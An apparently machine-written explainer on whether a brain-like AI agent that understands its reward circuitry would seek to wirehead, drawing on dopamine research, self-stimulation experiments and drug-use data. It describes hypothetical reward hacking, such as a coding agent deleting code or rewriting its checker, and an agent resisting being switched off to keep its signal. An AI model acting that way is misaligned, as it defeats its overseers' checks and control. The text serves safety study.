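# Whether a brain-like agent that understands its own reward circuitry would want the reward signal

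## The question and the parts of a reward-learning brain

Cocaine acts on the system the brain uses to learn what is worth pursuing. It prolongs the effect of dopamine, a chemical messenger, on the cells that receive it. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) gives this as part of the reason the drug is addictive. A neuroscientist can know the mechanism in detail and predict with confidence that a dose would feel intensely good, yet feel no desire for it. Reading about the drug's pharmacology generally does not create the craving that taking it can.

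Some researchers in AI safety ask whether a hypothetical "brain-like" agent, a machine built on similar principles, would be the same. Such an agent would learn a model of the world and use a built-in reward signal to learn what is valuable. It might eventually also learn that the signal exists and how its own circuitry produces it. On one view, it would then come to value the signal and would seize or tamper with the source. On the other view, its values would attach to the things in the world that came before reward, much as a person's attach to friends or work, and would stay there. The difference matters for safety because an agent that wants the signal also has a reason to stop people from switching the signal off.

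### What the agent consults when it chooses

In everyday use, "reward" can mean several different things. The *reward signal* is the number, or its neural counterpart, that a learning system receives from moment to moment and that changes what the system values. The *reward function* is the fixed rule or circuit that computes the signal, such as a circuit that responds to sugar on a hungry animal's tongue. The *value function* is a learned estimate of how good a situation or plan is, taking into account what is likely to follow. The *world-model* is the agent's learned knowledge of what leads to what, and the *self-model* is the part of the world-model that represents the agent itself, including its reward circuitry.

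An agent is *model-based* if it uses a world-model to predict the consequences of possible plans and picks the plan it rates best. Suppose a model-based mouse reaches a fork in a tunnel. Its world-model predicts that the left branch leads to a place where a certain sound plays and the right branch to an empty box. Its value function rates the first at 0.9 and the second at 0.1, so the mouse goes left. The reward function doesn't directly affect that choice, but it shaped both ratings on earlier visits and will shape them again after this one. If someone had removed the cheese the mouse found on the left on earlier visits, the mouse would still go left this time.

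The neuroscientist's indifference fits this scheme. The self-model contains the facts about cocaine and uses them to predict the drug's effect accurately. The value function has not been trained on the drug, so it assigns little value to the imagined dose. An agent can therefore predict a large reward signal without wanting it.

An engineer could instead build a planner that predicts the reward signal at each step of an imagined plan and adds up the predictions. Predicting a very large signal raises the plan's score even if the planner has never received such a signal. So some of the disagreement about what "a reinforcement learner" would do comes from people having different designs in mind.

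### How value forms

The standard account of how a value function forms is temporal-difference learning, an algorithm that the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto brought into psychology and biology in the early 1980s. After each step the learner computes an error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the situation the learner has left, s′ is the one it has reached, r is the reward signal that came with the step, and V is the value function. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The first two terms give what the step was worth, and the last gives what the learner expected. The learner then moves its old estimate part of the way toward the new evidence using the update V(s) ← V(s) + αδ, where α is the learning rate.

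de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, illustrates the error with a mouse that hears a sound and then receives cheese, with r = 1. Let γ be 1 and α be 0.5, and let nothing of value follow the cheese, so that V(s′) is 0. The sound starts out worthless and gains value with each pairing:

| Pairing | V(sound) before | δ | V(sound) after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
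| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

The error halves each time because the mouse increasingly expects the cheese. If the cheese doesn't appear the fourth time, δ is 0 − 0.875 and the sound's value drops to about 0.44.

Suppose that after the third pairing a light starts to come on before the sound. The step from light to sound brings no cheese, so r is 0, but it takes the mouse from a situation worth 0 to one worth 0.875. The error is 0.875, and the light gains a value of about 0.44 before the cheese arrives. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* gives the intuition that if value jumps upward in a way the learner could have predicted, the earlier situations were undervalued. Value thus spreads backward from reward to whatever reliably precedes it. This is the mechanism behind the view that an agent's values end up attached to things in the world.

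The same arithmetic suggests how a drug might cause addiction. With cheese, the error shrinks to zero as expectation catches up. A drug that forced δ to 1 on every occasion, whatever the user expected, would add 0.5 to the value of taking it each time, without limit. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, mention this explanation of addiction as runaway prediction error and note that researchers still argue over whether it is true. On this explanation, the process starts with the first dose, so a learner that has never taken the drug would have no runaway error.

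### Why neuroscientists read dopamine as the error

Schultz and colleagues linked the algorithm to recordings from single dopamine cells in monkeys. In one task, a monkey received a little fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. Early in training, most of the cells fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, they responded to the light instead of the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing fell below its resting rate at the moment the juice was due. This was more than a second after the light, and no other event marked the time.

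These are the three cases of δ, which is positive when reward is unexpected, zero when it arrives as expected, and negative when an expected reward fails to arrive. The burst at the light is the result of value spreading backward from the reward. Schultz and colleagues found these responses in 55 to 80 percent of the dopamine cells. Puffs of air and drops of salt water did not set off the same bursts.

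Experiments that manipulate dopamine neurons give better evidence than a match of this kind, which could still be a coincidence of timing. Dudhabhate and Costa describe a 2013 experiment in which Steinberg and colleagues used light to activate dopamine neurons in rats. The rats then learned about a cue they would otherwise have ignored because another cue already predicted the reward. Other groups inhibited the same kind of neuron and produced the effect of a negative error. The basic finding has also held up across tasks, species and recording methods.

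On this reading, dopamine carries the correction, δ, and the reward, r, is only one of the inputs to the dopamine cells. A drug that boosts dopamine therefore produces a false correction, which interferes with learning more directly than an unusually large helping of cheese does. This is one reason to be careful about treating cocaine as simply "a lot of reward".

*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) seriously challenges this reading. In the experiment, thirsty mice heard a quarter-second tone followed by a drop of sugar water. One group had about 60 seconds between trials and 50 pairings a day; the other had about 600 seconds and six pairings a day. Temporal-difference models normally learn from each pairing, so the first group should have learned much sooner. Instead, the widely spaced mice learned in 8.8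 pairings on average, while the others needed 94. The dopamine response to the tone appeared after 3.6 pairings in the widely spaced group and 36 in the other. Total training time before learning was about equal, so the closely spaced mice learned roughly a tenth as much per pairing.

Burke and colleagues explain this with a model that works backward from rewards to cues. When a reward arrives, the animal updates its estimate of how often the cue came before that reward, p(c|r), and converts this into a forecast with Bayes' rule, p(r|c) = p(c|r) · p(r)/p(c). For the conversion to be consistent, each reward has to count for more when rewards are rare. None of the standard temporal-difference settings they tried gave the proportional pattern. A version whose learning rate they scaled by hand to the interval came closer but still fit less well than their model. The proportional rule was itself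 inaccurate when trials were an hour apart, where the mice took 3.6 pairings and strict proportion predicted 1.3.

Researchers still disagree about whether dopamine supports forward prediction or retrospective learning. Qian and colleagues reported that extra rewards weaken a learned cue's association with reward more when they arrive unannounced than when another cue signals them, which favors forward prediction. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* argues that cues for the same reward can come to share a representation, which would protect the original association and give the same result. Dudhabhate and Costa go further than either side, citing experiments in which dopamine supports learning without any reward. They think the field is probably moving toward a framework that either greatly improves the temporal-difference account or abandons it.

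The choice between the backward-looking model and the temporal-difference rule matters less to the question about wireheading than one might expect. In both, the association between a cue and a reward changes when a reward arrives, so both allow for the neuroscientist who knows about cocaine and does not want it. The findings on learning without reward pose more of a problem, because they suggest that dopamine also helps build the world-model and that knowing and valuing are less clearly separated in a brain than in the equations.

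### A learning part and a steering part

The equations don't specify where r comes from. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Steven Byrnes (2026), a physicist turned AI safety researcher, places the human reward function mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. He argues that all human desires, including those for compassion and justice, come from this function directly or indirectly. He divides the brain into two parts. The *learning subsystem*, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, starts with almost no knowledge and learns over a lifetime. The *steering subsystem*, made up chiefly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists mostly of circuits that evolution fixed in advance, and it supplies the signals that train the learning subsystem.

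A scientist who blunders in front of an admired colleague feels shame, yet no inborn circuit can contain the concept "admired colleague". An essay in the magazine *Asterisk* describes Byrnes's explanation. The learning subsystem contains many small predictors, which Byrnes calls Thought Assessors, and each learns to forecast one reaction of the steering subsystem from what the person is thinking. One forecasts tears, another goosebumps, and another how good or bad the thought is overall. That last predictor works roughly like a value function, and it allows concepts that are not inborn to motivate the person.

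In this picture, the neuroscientist's knowledge of dopamine is a set of concepts in the learning subsystem, like knowledge of tax law or football. The circuits that compute reward are elsewhere and contain no such concepts. So there is no built-in link between understanding the reward signal and wanting it, and any link has to be learned.

All of this is one hypothesis, which the *Asterisk* essay, though sympathetic, still calls "far from validated in its details". The essay cites a survey of the mouse brain that found a disproportionate share of distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This fits the theory, which would need a varied steering subsystem in those regions, but the variety of cell types does not by itself show what the cells compute. Byrnes expects strong disagreement from most evolutionary psychologists, including Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven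 Pinker, who hold that evolution built specialized knowledge into the cortex. If they are right, some concepts come with values attached, and conclusions about a machine that learns everything from scratch would apply less well to people, and vice versa.

### Wireheading and its neighbors

Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to have a "reward function slot" in its source code that programmers can fill however they like. An agent can collect reward its programmers didn't intend in several ways, and the differences between them affect what counts as evidence.

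Suppose a coding agent's reward depends on a program that checks a file for memory leaks, a common software fault. The agent could delete all the code in the file, since an empty file has no leaks (the deletion example is Byrnes's). This is *specification gaming*, in which the agent earns reward by an unintended route without changing the reward mechanism. The agent could instead rewrite the checker so that every file passes. This is *reward tampering*, which means changing the reward function, its inputs or its output. Or the agent could write the highest possible score straight into the memory that holds its reward signal. This is *wireheading*, the extreme case of tampering, in which the agent produces the signal directly and bypasses whatever the signal was meant to track. The word comes from experiments in which rats pressed a bar to stimulate their own brains through an implanted electrode.

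An agent can game a specification without a model of itself. It can find an exploit by trial and error and repeat it because it was rewarded. Deliberate wireheading requires the agent to represent its own reward signal and to rate a plan highly because the plan raises that signal. Even a long record of gaming is therefore weak evidence that an agent wants reward as such.

### Teacher or target

Textbooks treat reward both as the signal that trains a reinforcement learner and as the quantity whose expected total an ideal learner maximizes. The University of Michigan philosopher de Font-Reaulx argues that in natural agents the training signal and the goal are different. If the signal were also the goal, the best possible life would consist of pressing a button that produces it, but people regard such behavior as pathological and can resist it on reflection. If the goal were instead whatever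 a person has come to want for its own sake, such as proving a theorem, a theory would have to explain how the person learned to want it.

de Font-Reaulx's answer is that reward signals are evidence about value, in the way that signals from the retina are evidence about distance. A manufactured signal is then like an optical illusion, and someone who knows the source can discount it. This would explain why the neuroscientist is unmoved, but it describes a rational agent, and the temporal-difference rule contains no term for where r came from. A learner that applies the rule mechanically will raise its estimate after a forged signal just as it does after a real one. de Font-Reaulx concedes a related point: if the signal misleads systematically, as sweetness does about healthy food, simple temporal-difference learning does not arrive at the right values.

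The dispute between reward as teacher and reward as target is easier to handle as three narrower questions:

1. Does knowing about the reward circuit create a desire for the signal?
2. Does experiencing direct control of the circuit create one?
3. If a desire forms, does it outrank the agent's other desires?

The neuroscientist's case suggests that the answer to the first question is no, at least for people and cocaine. But knowledge sometimes changes desire without new experience. In de Font-Reaulx's example, someone wants a donut, reads "600 calories" on the label, and wants it less. The label works because the person already cares about something that calories affect. Similarly, an agent that already valued some concept close to "my reward signal is high" could want to use a new way of raising the signal as soon as it learned of one. Whether such a concept gains value in ordinary life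 depends on *credit assignment*, the process that determines which active concepts gain or lose value when reward differs from what the agent predicted. Timing and built-in biases both affect credit assignment.

Once an agent has pressed the button, its learning rule treats the signal as real reward, and the value of pressing goes up. An agent that understands this about itself may decline to try the button, as many people decline to try heroin. Avoiding an experience because one foresees that it would change what one wants is called *deliberate incomplete exploration*. An agent can do this only if it learns about the button before pressing it and its existing values are strong enough to keep it from pressing.

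The third question distinguishes a *weak wireheading drive*, which is wanting more reward signal all else being equal, from a *strong* one, which is wanting it above everything else. Most people like to feel good but will give up some pleasure for their children or their work, which looks like the weak kind. Even a weak drive could be dangerous in an artificial agent if the signal were easy to take and few of the agent's other desires weighed against taking it.

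## 1954 onward: animals and patients given a switch to their own reward circuits

Since the 1950s, experimenters have let animals, and a small number of people, stimulate their own brains. These experiments are the most direct tests of whether experience controlling the reward circuit creates a desire to keep controlling it.

This research began with a surgical mistake at McGill University. James Olds, a psychologist new to brain surgery, and Peter Milner, a graduate student, wanted to study a region of the midbrain involved in arousal. According to Norgren's *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (2015), the first electrode Olds placed in a rat's brain ended up well forward of its target. If Olds switched on the current while the rat was in one corner of a table top, the rat tended to go back to that corner. When he chose a different spot, the rat came to prefer that one instead.

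For Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, the two then tested 15 rats in a box with a lever that delivered a current of between 0.5 and 5 volts. They counted the share of 30-second intervals in which a rat responded at least once, with the current on and with it off. A set of school revision notes, SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, reproduces the results:

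| Electrode site | Rats | Current on | Current off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septal area | 4 | 75–92% | 6–21% |
| Mammillothalamic tract | 1 | 71% | 9% |
| Cingulate cortex | 2 | 36–37% | 9–10% |
| Tegmentum | 2 | 2–77% | 1–81% |
| Hippocampus | 1 | 11% | 14% |
| Corpus callosum | 1 | 6% | 3% |
| Caudate | 1 | 4% | 4% |
| Medial lemniscus | 1 | 0% | 4% |
| Medial geniculate | 2 | 0% | 21–31% |

The four rats with electrodes in the septal area, deep in the front of the brain, pressed the lever through most of the session and largely stopped when the current was turned off. At several other sites the current made little difference. The two rats with electrodes in the medial geniculate pressed only when the current was off, so they probably found it unpleasant. The percentages are good evidence that the current worked as a reward, but they don't show that the rats pressed frantically, since a rat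 that pressed twice a minute at even intervals would score 100 percent.

Rats pressed the pedal more often when the electrodes were better placed. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reported about 200 presses an hour at the front of the forebrain, around 5,000 in the posterior hypothalamus and as many as 7,000 in part of the tegmentum. Rats pressed a pedal that delivered no stimulation about 25 times in the first hour and five times or fewer in each hour after that. In an early survey of 76 electrodes, 36 made rats stimulate themselves repeatedly, 11 made them avoid the pedal, and the other 29 had no motivational effect.

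At the best electrode sites, rats came to want the stimulation almost at once. After its first shock, a rat sniffed in the corners and handled whatever was in its path until it stepped on the pedal again. After the second or third press, it stopped wandering and pressed once or twice a second.

### How far the rats would go

Olds's 1958 paper describes one rat that pressed a lever for brain stimulation about 5,000 times an hour, with access for one hour a day. Another rat pressed around the clock, averaging a little over 2,000 presses an hour for 26 hours, then slept and resumed at the same rate. In the popular version of these experiments, the rats press until they collapse. A Macmillan textbook caption, *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*, combines the figures from the two animals, saying that some of Olds's rats pressed for 24 hours without rest, as often as 5,000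 times an hour.

The story has some basis, since Olds wrote that rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus continued "as long as physiological endurance permitted", but it doesn't fit rats with electrodes in the forebrain. One rat with a septal electrode pressed 1,000 times when it had an hour a day, and only 1,000 times in total when it had a full 24 hours.

The claim that rats chose stimulation over food has better support. In a 1956 magazine article, excerpted in HedWeb's *James Olds*, Olds described a rat that had gone 24 hours without food. He put mash at both ends of a T-shaped platform and stimulated the rat halfway along the right arm. It learned to go to that point and always stopped there, never reaching the food. The starvation story comes from a 1965 experiment by Routtenberg and Lindy. The neuroscientist Peter Shizgal writes in *Brain Stimulation Reward* that their rats could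 get food only in a chamber that also offered strong stimulation, and that they worked for the stimulation instead of eating, and starved.

Even so, the rats' desire had limits. Olds put a lever at each end of a box and an electrified grid between them. A rat got three pulses at one lever and then had to cross the grid for three more at the other, while Olds kept raising the shock to its feet. Well-fed rats tolerated far more pain for brain stimulation than rats that had missed a day's food did for a meal, but they stopped crossing when the shock became strong enough. Shizgal also cites experiments in which stimulation competed with the rewarding effect of a sweet solution and added to it, as if the brain measured both on one scale. The stimulation was a very large reward and, unlike food, didn't fill the stomach and curb the appetite for more. That is enough to explain much of the rats'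 reckless behavior without supposing that they wanted stimulation above everything else.

In the 1956 article, Olds switched off the current after half an hour, and the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. A single free shock started it pressing again. Perhaps the rat pressed only because each pulse made it want another. Olds tested this with a maze that had a pedal at the end. The rats' first run of each day, before they had received any stimulation that day, took over 100 seconds on day one, then about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the following days, so they were running toward something they remembered.

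The experiments also cast doubt on the idea of a single reward signal. Rats pressed more at some sites when they were hungry, and castrated rats pressed more at other sites when Olds gave them testosterone. Testosterone tended to reduce pressing at the sites where hunger increased it. Olds concluded that the reward system consists of subsystems for food, sex and other drives. If so, an electrode takes over only part of the system, which may be one reason results differed so much from site to site.

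### Patients who held the button

Unlike the rats that pressed levers, the patients whom doctors gave similar switches knew at least roughly what the switches did to their brains. This makes their cases more relevant to an agent that understands its own circuitry. There are very few such cases, though, and the most famous come from work that is now in disrepute.

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, began implanting electrodes in patients in 1950. Most of them came from the back wards of state mental hospitals. His 1963 paper *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* covers two patients and concludes that people will stimulate a site at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. Delgado, another brain-implant researcher, probably describes the same two patients in *Toward a Psychocivilized Society* (1969). According to Delgado, one was a man with narcolepsy who carried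 a stimulator with a built-in counter for 17 weeks. He pressed the button for one septal site most often. It made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he never reached one and often felt impatient and anxious. The button also greatly relieved his narcolepsy, so he had a medical reason to press it even if he didn't enjoy it. The second man, who had epilepsy, also pressed most for septal stimulation.

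People usually cite the case of patient B-19, a 24-year-old man with epilepsy. *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* (Moan and Heath, 1972) reported that stimulation produced pleasure, euphoria and sexual motivation. Heath gave B-19 a device that could stimulate several regions, and B-19 soon concentrated on the septal one. According to Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality*, he pressed the button 1,200 times in one three-hour session, and 1,500 and 900 times on two other occasions. In the three-hour session he averaged one press every nine seconds, slower than Olds's first rat in the lever box. He protested each time Heath's team took the unit away.

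Heath was trying to change B-19's sexual orientation, and B-19 agreed to take part while in police custody for possessing marijuana, which is hard to regard as free consent. The neuropsychologist Elliot Valenstein accused Heath of working without controls and of reading what he wanted into the data. A later ethics paper, *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"*, uses another of the Tulane group's self-stimulation experiments as its clear example of mind control. In that experiment, researchers implanted electrodes in eight structures of a man's brain and varied which of them his lever and button activated. The counts and protests from B-19 still deserve some weight, though much more than Heath's interpretation of them.

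A case from outside Tulane is harder to dismiss. In *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation*, Portenoy and colleagues (1986) examined a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in the right thalamus, in a nucleus that relays bodily sensation. She developed a compulsion to stimulate herself with it, accompanied by erotic sensations. While the current was on, her left side weakened and lost feeling, and her verbal abilities got worse. Portenoy and colleagues concluded that a person can become addicted to deep brain stimulation, which is treatment with implanted electrodes. One patient is enough to show that this can happen, but not to estimate how often it does.

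Results from larger groups suggest that this is unusual. Delgado summarizes results from 65 patients with schizophrenia or Parkinson's disease, who had a total of 643 electrode contacts. At 360 contacts the patients became relaxed or a little sleepy. At 31 they were in a definitely good mood and sometimes wanted more, and at eight they laughed out loud and wanted more. At three they had what the researchers labeled an "orgasm" and then wanted no more for a while. About 200 contacts produced anxiety, sadness or other unpleasant reactions, and 38 produced mixed reactions. Apart from those 38, the patients wanted more at no more than about 6 percent of the contacts.

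Septal stimulation looks less irresistible in patients who received it for pain. *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders* describes six people with severe pain, one of whom got satisfactory relief, and a later group in which 12 of 19 got partial relief. Higher intensities brought a feeling of well-being and relaxation. These responses were much milder than B-19's, but the patients were in severe pain and their doctors were measuring relief, not how much they wanted the stimulation.

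The human cases cast doubt on de Font-Reaulx's idea that someone who knows where a manufactured signal comes from can discount it. B-19 and Portenoy's patient both had every reason to know the source, yet they kept stimulating themselves. So for at least some people, knowing the source of the signal does not cancel its effect.

### Wanting without liking

The man with narcolepsy pressed most to stimulate a site that often left him anxious, which is puzzling if reward is the same as pleasure. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) distinguish "wanting", the pull that a reward or a cue for it exerts on attention and action, from liking, the pleasure of having the reward. They argue that dopamine produces wanting and is not needed for liking.

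Rats, like human infants, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so Berridge and colleagues used these reactions to measure liking. They destroyed 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in the striatum of some rats, which then never ate or drank voluntarily. But when the experimenters put a sweet solution into their mouths, these rats licked their lips as much as normal rats. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food harder but did not make them show more liking for it. People with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, still give milkshakes normal ratings.

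Shizgal notes that stimulating self-stimulation sites also fails to increase these signs of liking and may reduce them. The neuroscientist Roy Wise has contested the conclusion that wanting and liking are separate here. Other researchers dispute whether Heath's patients were describing pleasure, and rats can't report what they feel.

Given this distinction, a reward signal need not feel like anything, so we can't argue that an agent would seize its own signal because bliss is irresistible. The rats may also be a misleading guide to how such an agent would behave. If dopamine directly increases the pull of whatever the animal is dealing with, an electrode both teaches the rat that the lever is valuable and immediately draws it to the lever. An artificial agent whose reward signal only updated its value function would learn what was valuable without that immediate pull, and might behave less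 frantically.

### Light in place of current

An electrode excites every kind of cell near its tip, so the early experiments couldn't isolate the effect of dopamine. Researchers can now put a light-sensitive protein into a mouse's dopamine neurons and let the mouse activate them with a laser. In *Phasic excitation of ventral tegmental dopamine neurons*, eight mice had a lever that at first only turned on a small lamp, and they seldom pressed it. Once each press also delivered about half a second of laser pulses, they pressed it more often, and the rate began to level off by the third session. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, the experimenters swapped the active and inactive levers for three mice, and the mice switched too. Activating dopamine neurons is therefore enough to make mice want the stimulation, and they pursue it rather than a particular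 lever.

On the temporal-difference account, the laser works like a drug that forces a positive prediction error every time. Shizgal describes the self-stimulating rat on this view as "the victim of a hallucination of value", but points out that the account has trouble explaining why rats with long experience still choose stronger stimulation over weaker. The connections that store learned value can only get so strong, so both should end up equally attractive. One possible explanation is that electrodes usually excite dopamine cells indirectly, so the brain's own prediction could cancel the error as the rat learns. Light acts on the cells directly, so a prediction should be less able to cancel its effect.

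Pascoli, Python and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioned accumbal dopamine transients forecast individual preference for drug versus natural rewards*, measured dopamine while mice learned to press one lever for a drop of fat solution and another for a brief laser stimulation. As the mice learned, the dopamine response to the fat's arrival disappeared, as the theory predicts for an expected reward, but the response to the laser persisted. Because this prediction error never went away, one might expect every mouse to end up preferring the laser.

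When 68 trained mice could choose between the levers, only 19.1 percent preferred the laser, while 39.7 percent preferred the fat and 41.2 percent had no clear preference. The mice weren't hungry, so the fat had no special advantage. The laser didn't release more dopamine in the mice that preferred it than in the others. But the mice responded differently to the cues that came before each lever, and a mouse tended to choose the reward whose cue set off the larger burst of dopamine.

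The laser in that test delivered only two short bursts. Pascoli and colleagues then raised the number to 30 for 27 mice that already had a preference. Fourteen switched from fat to laser, seven had preferred the laser all along, and six still preferred the fat despite the fifteenfold increase. The share of animals that favor direct stimulation therefore depends heavily on the dose, and an agent that could set its own signal could raise the dose.

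Choosing the laser over a snack is also a weaker test than enduring pain for it. Pascoli and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which only some mice went on to stimulate their dopamine cells compulsively. In *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained mice to poke their noses into a hole for the laser, then added a foot shock to every third stimulation. Some mice quickly cut back, while others continued. In *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum*, 8 of 35 mice kept taking cocaine when punished in a similar way.

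Yang and colleagues sorted their mice with a clustering algorithm, which will divide almost any set of animals into groups, so the two types may be less distinct than they look. Stronger motivation does not obviously explain which mice persisted, because the two groups gave up at similar points in a test where each stimulation required more pokes than the last. But they differed in how often they poked the active hole and how many stimulations they obtained, so Yang and colleagues suggest that a mouse's history with the laser may have affected its response to punishment. The superior colliculus, a midbrain area involved in defensive reactions, also responded less to the shock in the persistent mice. Suppressing that area made mice that had quit more willing to take the shocks, and activating it in persistent mice reduced their self-stimulation.

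Direct control of the reward circuit thus creates a desire for stimulation quickly and fairly reliably, once the stimulation reaches the right cells. How much an animal will give up for it varies widely, even among laboratory mice with the same training. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the mice seem to have differed partly in how much weight they gave the shock relative to the stimulation.

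## 1970s onward: how people behave when drugs or artificial bliss are within reach

Drugs give ordinary people something like the lever in Olds's box. Cocaine acts directly on the user's reward circuitry, and most adults roughly know this. People who know about a drug but never take it are evidence on whether knowledge alone creates a desire, while those who take it and stop are evidence on whether experience creates a desire strong enough to outrank their others. But people in both groups chose whether to try the drug, so the groups may have differed beforehand. Soldiers and patients who were exposed to a drug because of a war or an illness are useful because their exposure depended less on their own tastes.

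### People who know about a drug and never take it

According to UN News (2026), an estimated 331 million people used drugs in 2024, or 6.2 percent of the world's population aged 15 to 64. Cannabis had 256 million users, opioids 63 million and cocaine 25 million, so about one person in 200 in that age range used cocaine. Lifetime figures are more relevant here, because trying a drug once is enough to experience it. SAMHSA's *2025 NSDUH Detailed Tables*, which report a US government survey of people aged 12 and older, show that 14.1 percent had ever used cocaine, 5.3 percent methamphetamine and 2.2 percent heroin. About 98 percent of Americans in that age range have never tried heroin, though nearly all have presumably heard that it feels extremely good.

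Many people who don't use a drug never had much of a chance to. In Australia's *National Drug Strategy Household Survey 2016*, 5.5 percent of people aged 14 or older had had an opportunity to use methamphetamine or amphetamines in the previous year, and 1.4 percent had used them. Roughly a quarter of the people with an opportunity took it, so the 98.6 percent abstention rate for the whole population overstates people's restraint. People who want a drug also go looking for it, so opportunity isn't random.

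The same survey asked people who had never used illicit drugs why they hadn't, and let them give several reasons. Seventy-three percent said they were not interested, 43 percent were worried about their health or about becoming addicted, and 31 percent were worried about the law. The 2019 answers, reported in Emmanuel Centre's *Illicit Drug Use in Australia*, were almost identical. In *Attributions for Abstinence From Illicit Drugs by University Students*, Rosenberg, Baylen and colleagues (2008) found a similar ranking among students, who gave more weight to lack of interest, possible harm and their own values than to cost, availability or fear of the law.

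People who avoid drugs because they aren't interested resemble the neuroscientist who is indifferent to cocaine. A person who avoids heroin because they expect to want more of it is instead engaging in deliberate incomplete exploration. The Australian figures suggest that this is common, although the survey combined fear of addiction with other health worries.

Most people try a drug when it is cheap, legal and socially normal. The US survey found that 82 percent of people had used alcohol or nicotine at some point and 46.9 percent had used marijuana, which is legal in many states. People who try a drug aren't necessarily seeking the reward signal. Among Australians who had used an illicit drug, 65 percent gave curiosity as a reason for their first use and 50 percent said that friends or family had used it or offered it. Still, a general indifference to drugs can't be the only reason that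 the figures for heroin are low.

Some people refuse alcohol all their lives. Bernards, Graham and colleagues (2009), in *‘I have no interest in drinking’*, compared 3,338 lifelong abstainers in eight countries with 3,105 former drinkers. The abstainers were more likely to give lack of interest, religion and upbringing as reasons for not drinking. Religion and upbringing can give a person values before they encounter a drug, and those values then keep them from learning what the drug is like.

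### People who try a drug and stop

Doctors diagnose dependence from signs such as loss of control over use, continued use despite harm, tolerance and withdrawal. Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues estimated how many users get that far in *Probability and predictors of transition from first use to dependence* (2011), using interviews from a large, nationally representative survey of US adults. Drug Policy Facts, a website that collects research findings, reproduces their estimates:

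| Drug | Users in the sample | Dependent within ten years | Dependent at some time in life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | 15,918 | 15.6% | 67.5% |
| Alcohol | 28,907 | 11.0% | 22.7% |
| Cocaine | 2,259 | 14.8% | 20.9% |
| Cannabis | 7,389 | 5.9% | 8.9% |

The nicotine figure is probably too high for people who merely try a cigarette, because the survey counted smokers as users only after about 100 cigarettes. Even so, smokers are much more likely than cocaine users to become dependent over a lifetime, although a cigarette gives a far milder high. The intensity of a drug's effect is therefore a poor guide to how strongly people will come to want it. Smokers take hundreds of small doses a week, each arriving a few seconds after a puff, so the learning process has many chances to raise the value of smoking.

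Heroin users become dependent faster. In US data from 2002 to 2016, about 30 percent became dependent within a year of first use, according to Michigan State University's *About 30 percent of new heroin users become dependent* (2018). Estimates also rise when researchers count milder problems. *Conditional Probabilities of Substance Use Disorders and Associated Risk Factors*, based on a survey of 8,841 Australian adults, counts any substance use disorder and puts the lifetime probability at 50.4 percent for stimulant users, 46.6 percent for opioid users and 34.1 percent for cannabis users. In *Prevalence of Substance Use Disorders by Time Since First Substance Use*, 20.1 percent of adolescents had a cannabis use disorder more than three years after first trying the drug, compared with 10.9 percent of young adults.

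On any of these estimates, roughly half or more of the people who try an illicit drug never develop a disorder. This is a problem for the simplest version of the runaway-error account, in which anyone with continued access to cocaine should come to want it above everything else. Either the error doesn't run away in most people, or other values and circumstances keep them from taking enough doses for it to matter.

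The second possibility deserves some weight, because many people take very few doses. In the Australian survey, 46 percent of former illicit drug users said they had tried drugs only once. Someone who smokes a joint at a party, feels sick and never does it again has not resisted a powerful desire. People who suspect they are prone to addiction may also avoid the drug, which would make it look less addictive than it is. And people can be dependent on a drug without having a strong wireheading drive. Many dependent smokers hold down jobs, raise children and want to quit. In the Australian survey, about one in ten people who misused painkillers could not stop or cut down even though they wanted to, which shows that they still had other desires, even if they could not always act on them.

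### Why a reward maximizer would often abstain too

The main weakness of the drug evidence is that even an agent that cared only about its reward signal might refuse drugs if it looked far enough ahead. Drugs are expensive, often illegal and bad for the user's health, and the high usually weakens with repeated use.

Suppose such an agent gets 10 units of reward on an ordinary day and expects to live another 1,000 days. A first dose adds 50 units that day but carries a one-in-five chance of dependence, close to the lifetime risk for cocaine users. A dependent day is worth only 8 units, because tolerance has weakened the high and drug use brings expense, illness and trouble with the police. An average day after the first dose is then worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.6 units.

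| Choice | First day | Average later day | Total over 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never try the drug | 10 | 10 | 10,000 |
| Try the drug | 60 | 9.6 | about 9,650 |
| Press a free button every day that gives the same high without tolerance or harm | 60 | 60 | 60,000 |

The agent turns down the drug and presses the button. But if it has only 100 days left, it takes the drug, because its total is about 1,010 units with the drug and 1,000 without it. The two totals are equal at 126 days. These numbers are invented, but any numbers with a brief benefit and a lasting harm give the same pattern.

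Someone who cares about friends and work, and not about reward as such, would also refuse heroin, so most people's refusal does little to show whether they want reward for its own sake. An artificial agent that could edit its own reward signal would be like the agent with the button, unless people noticed and punished it.

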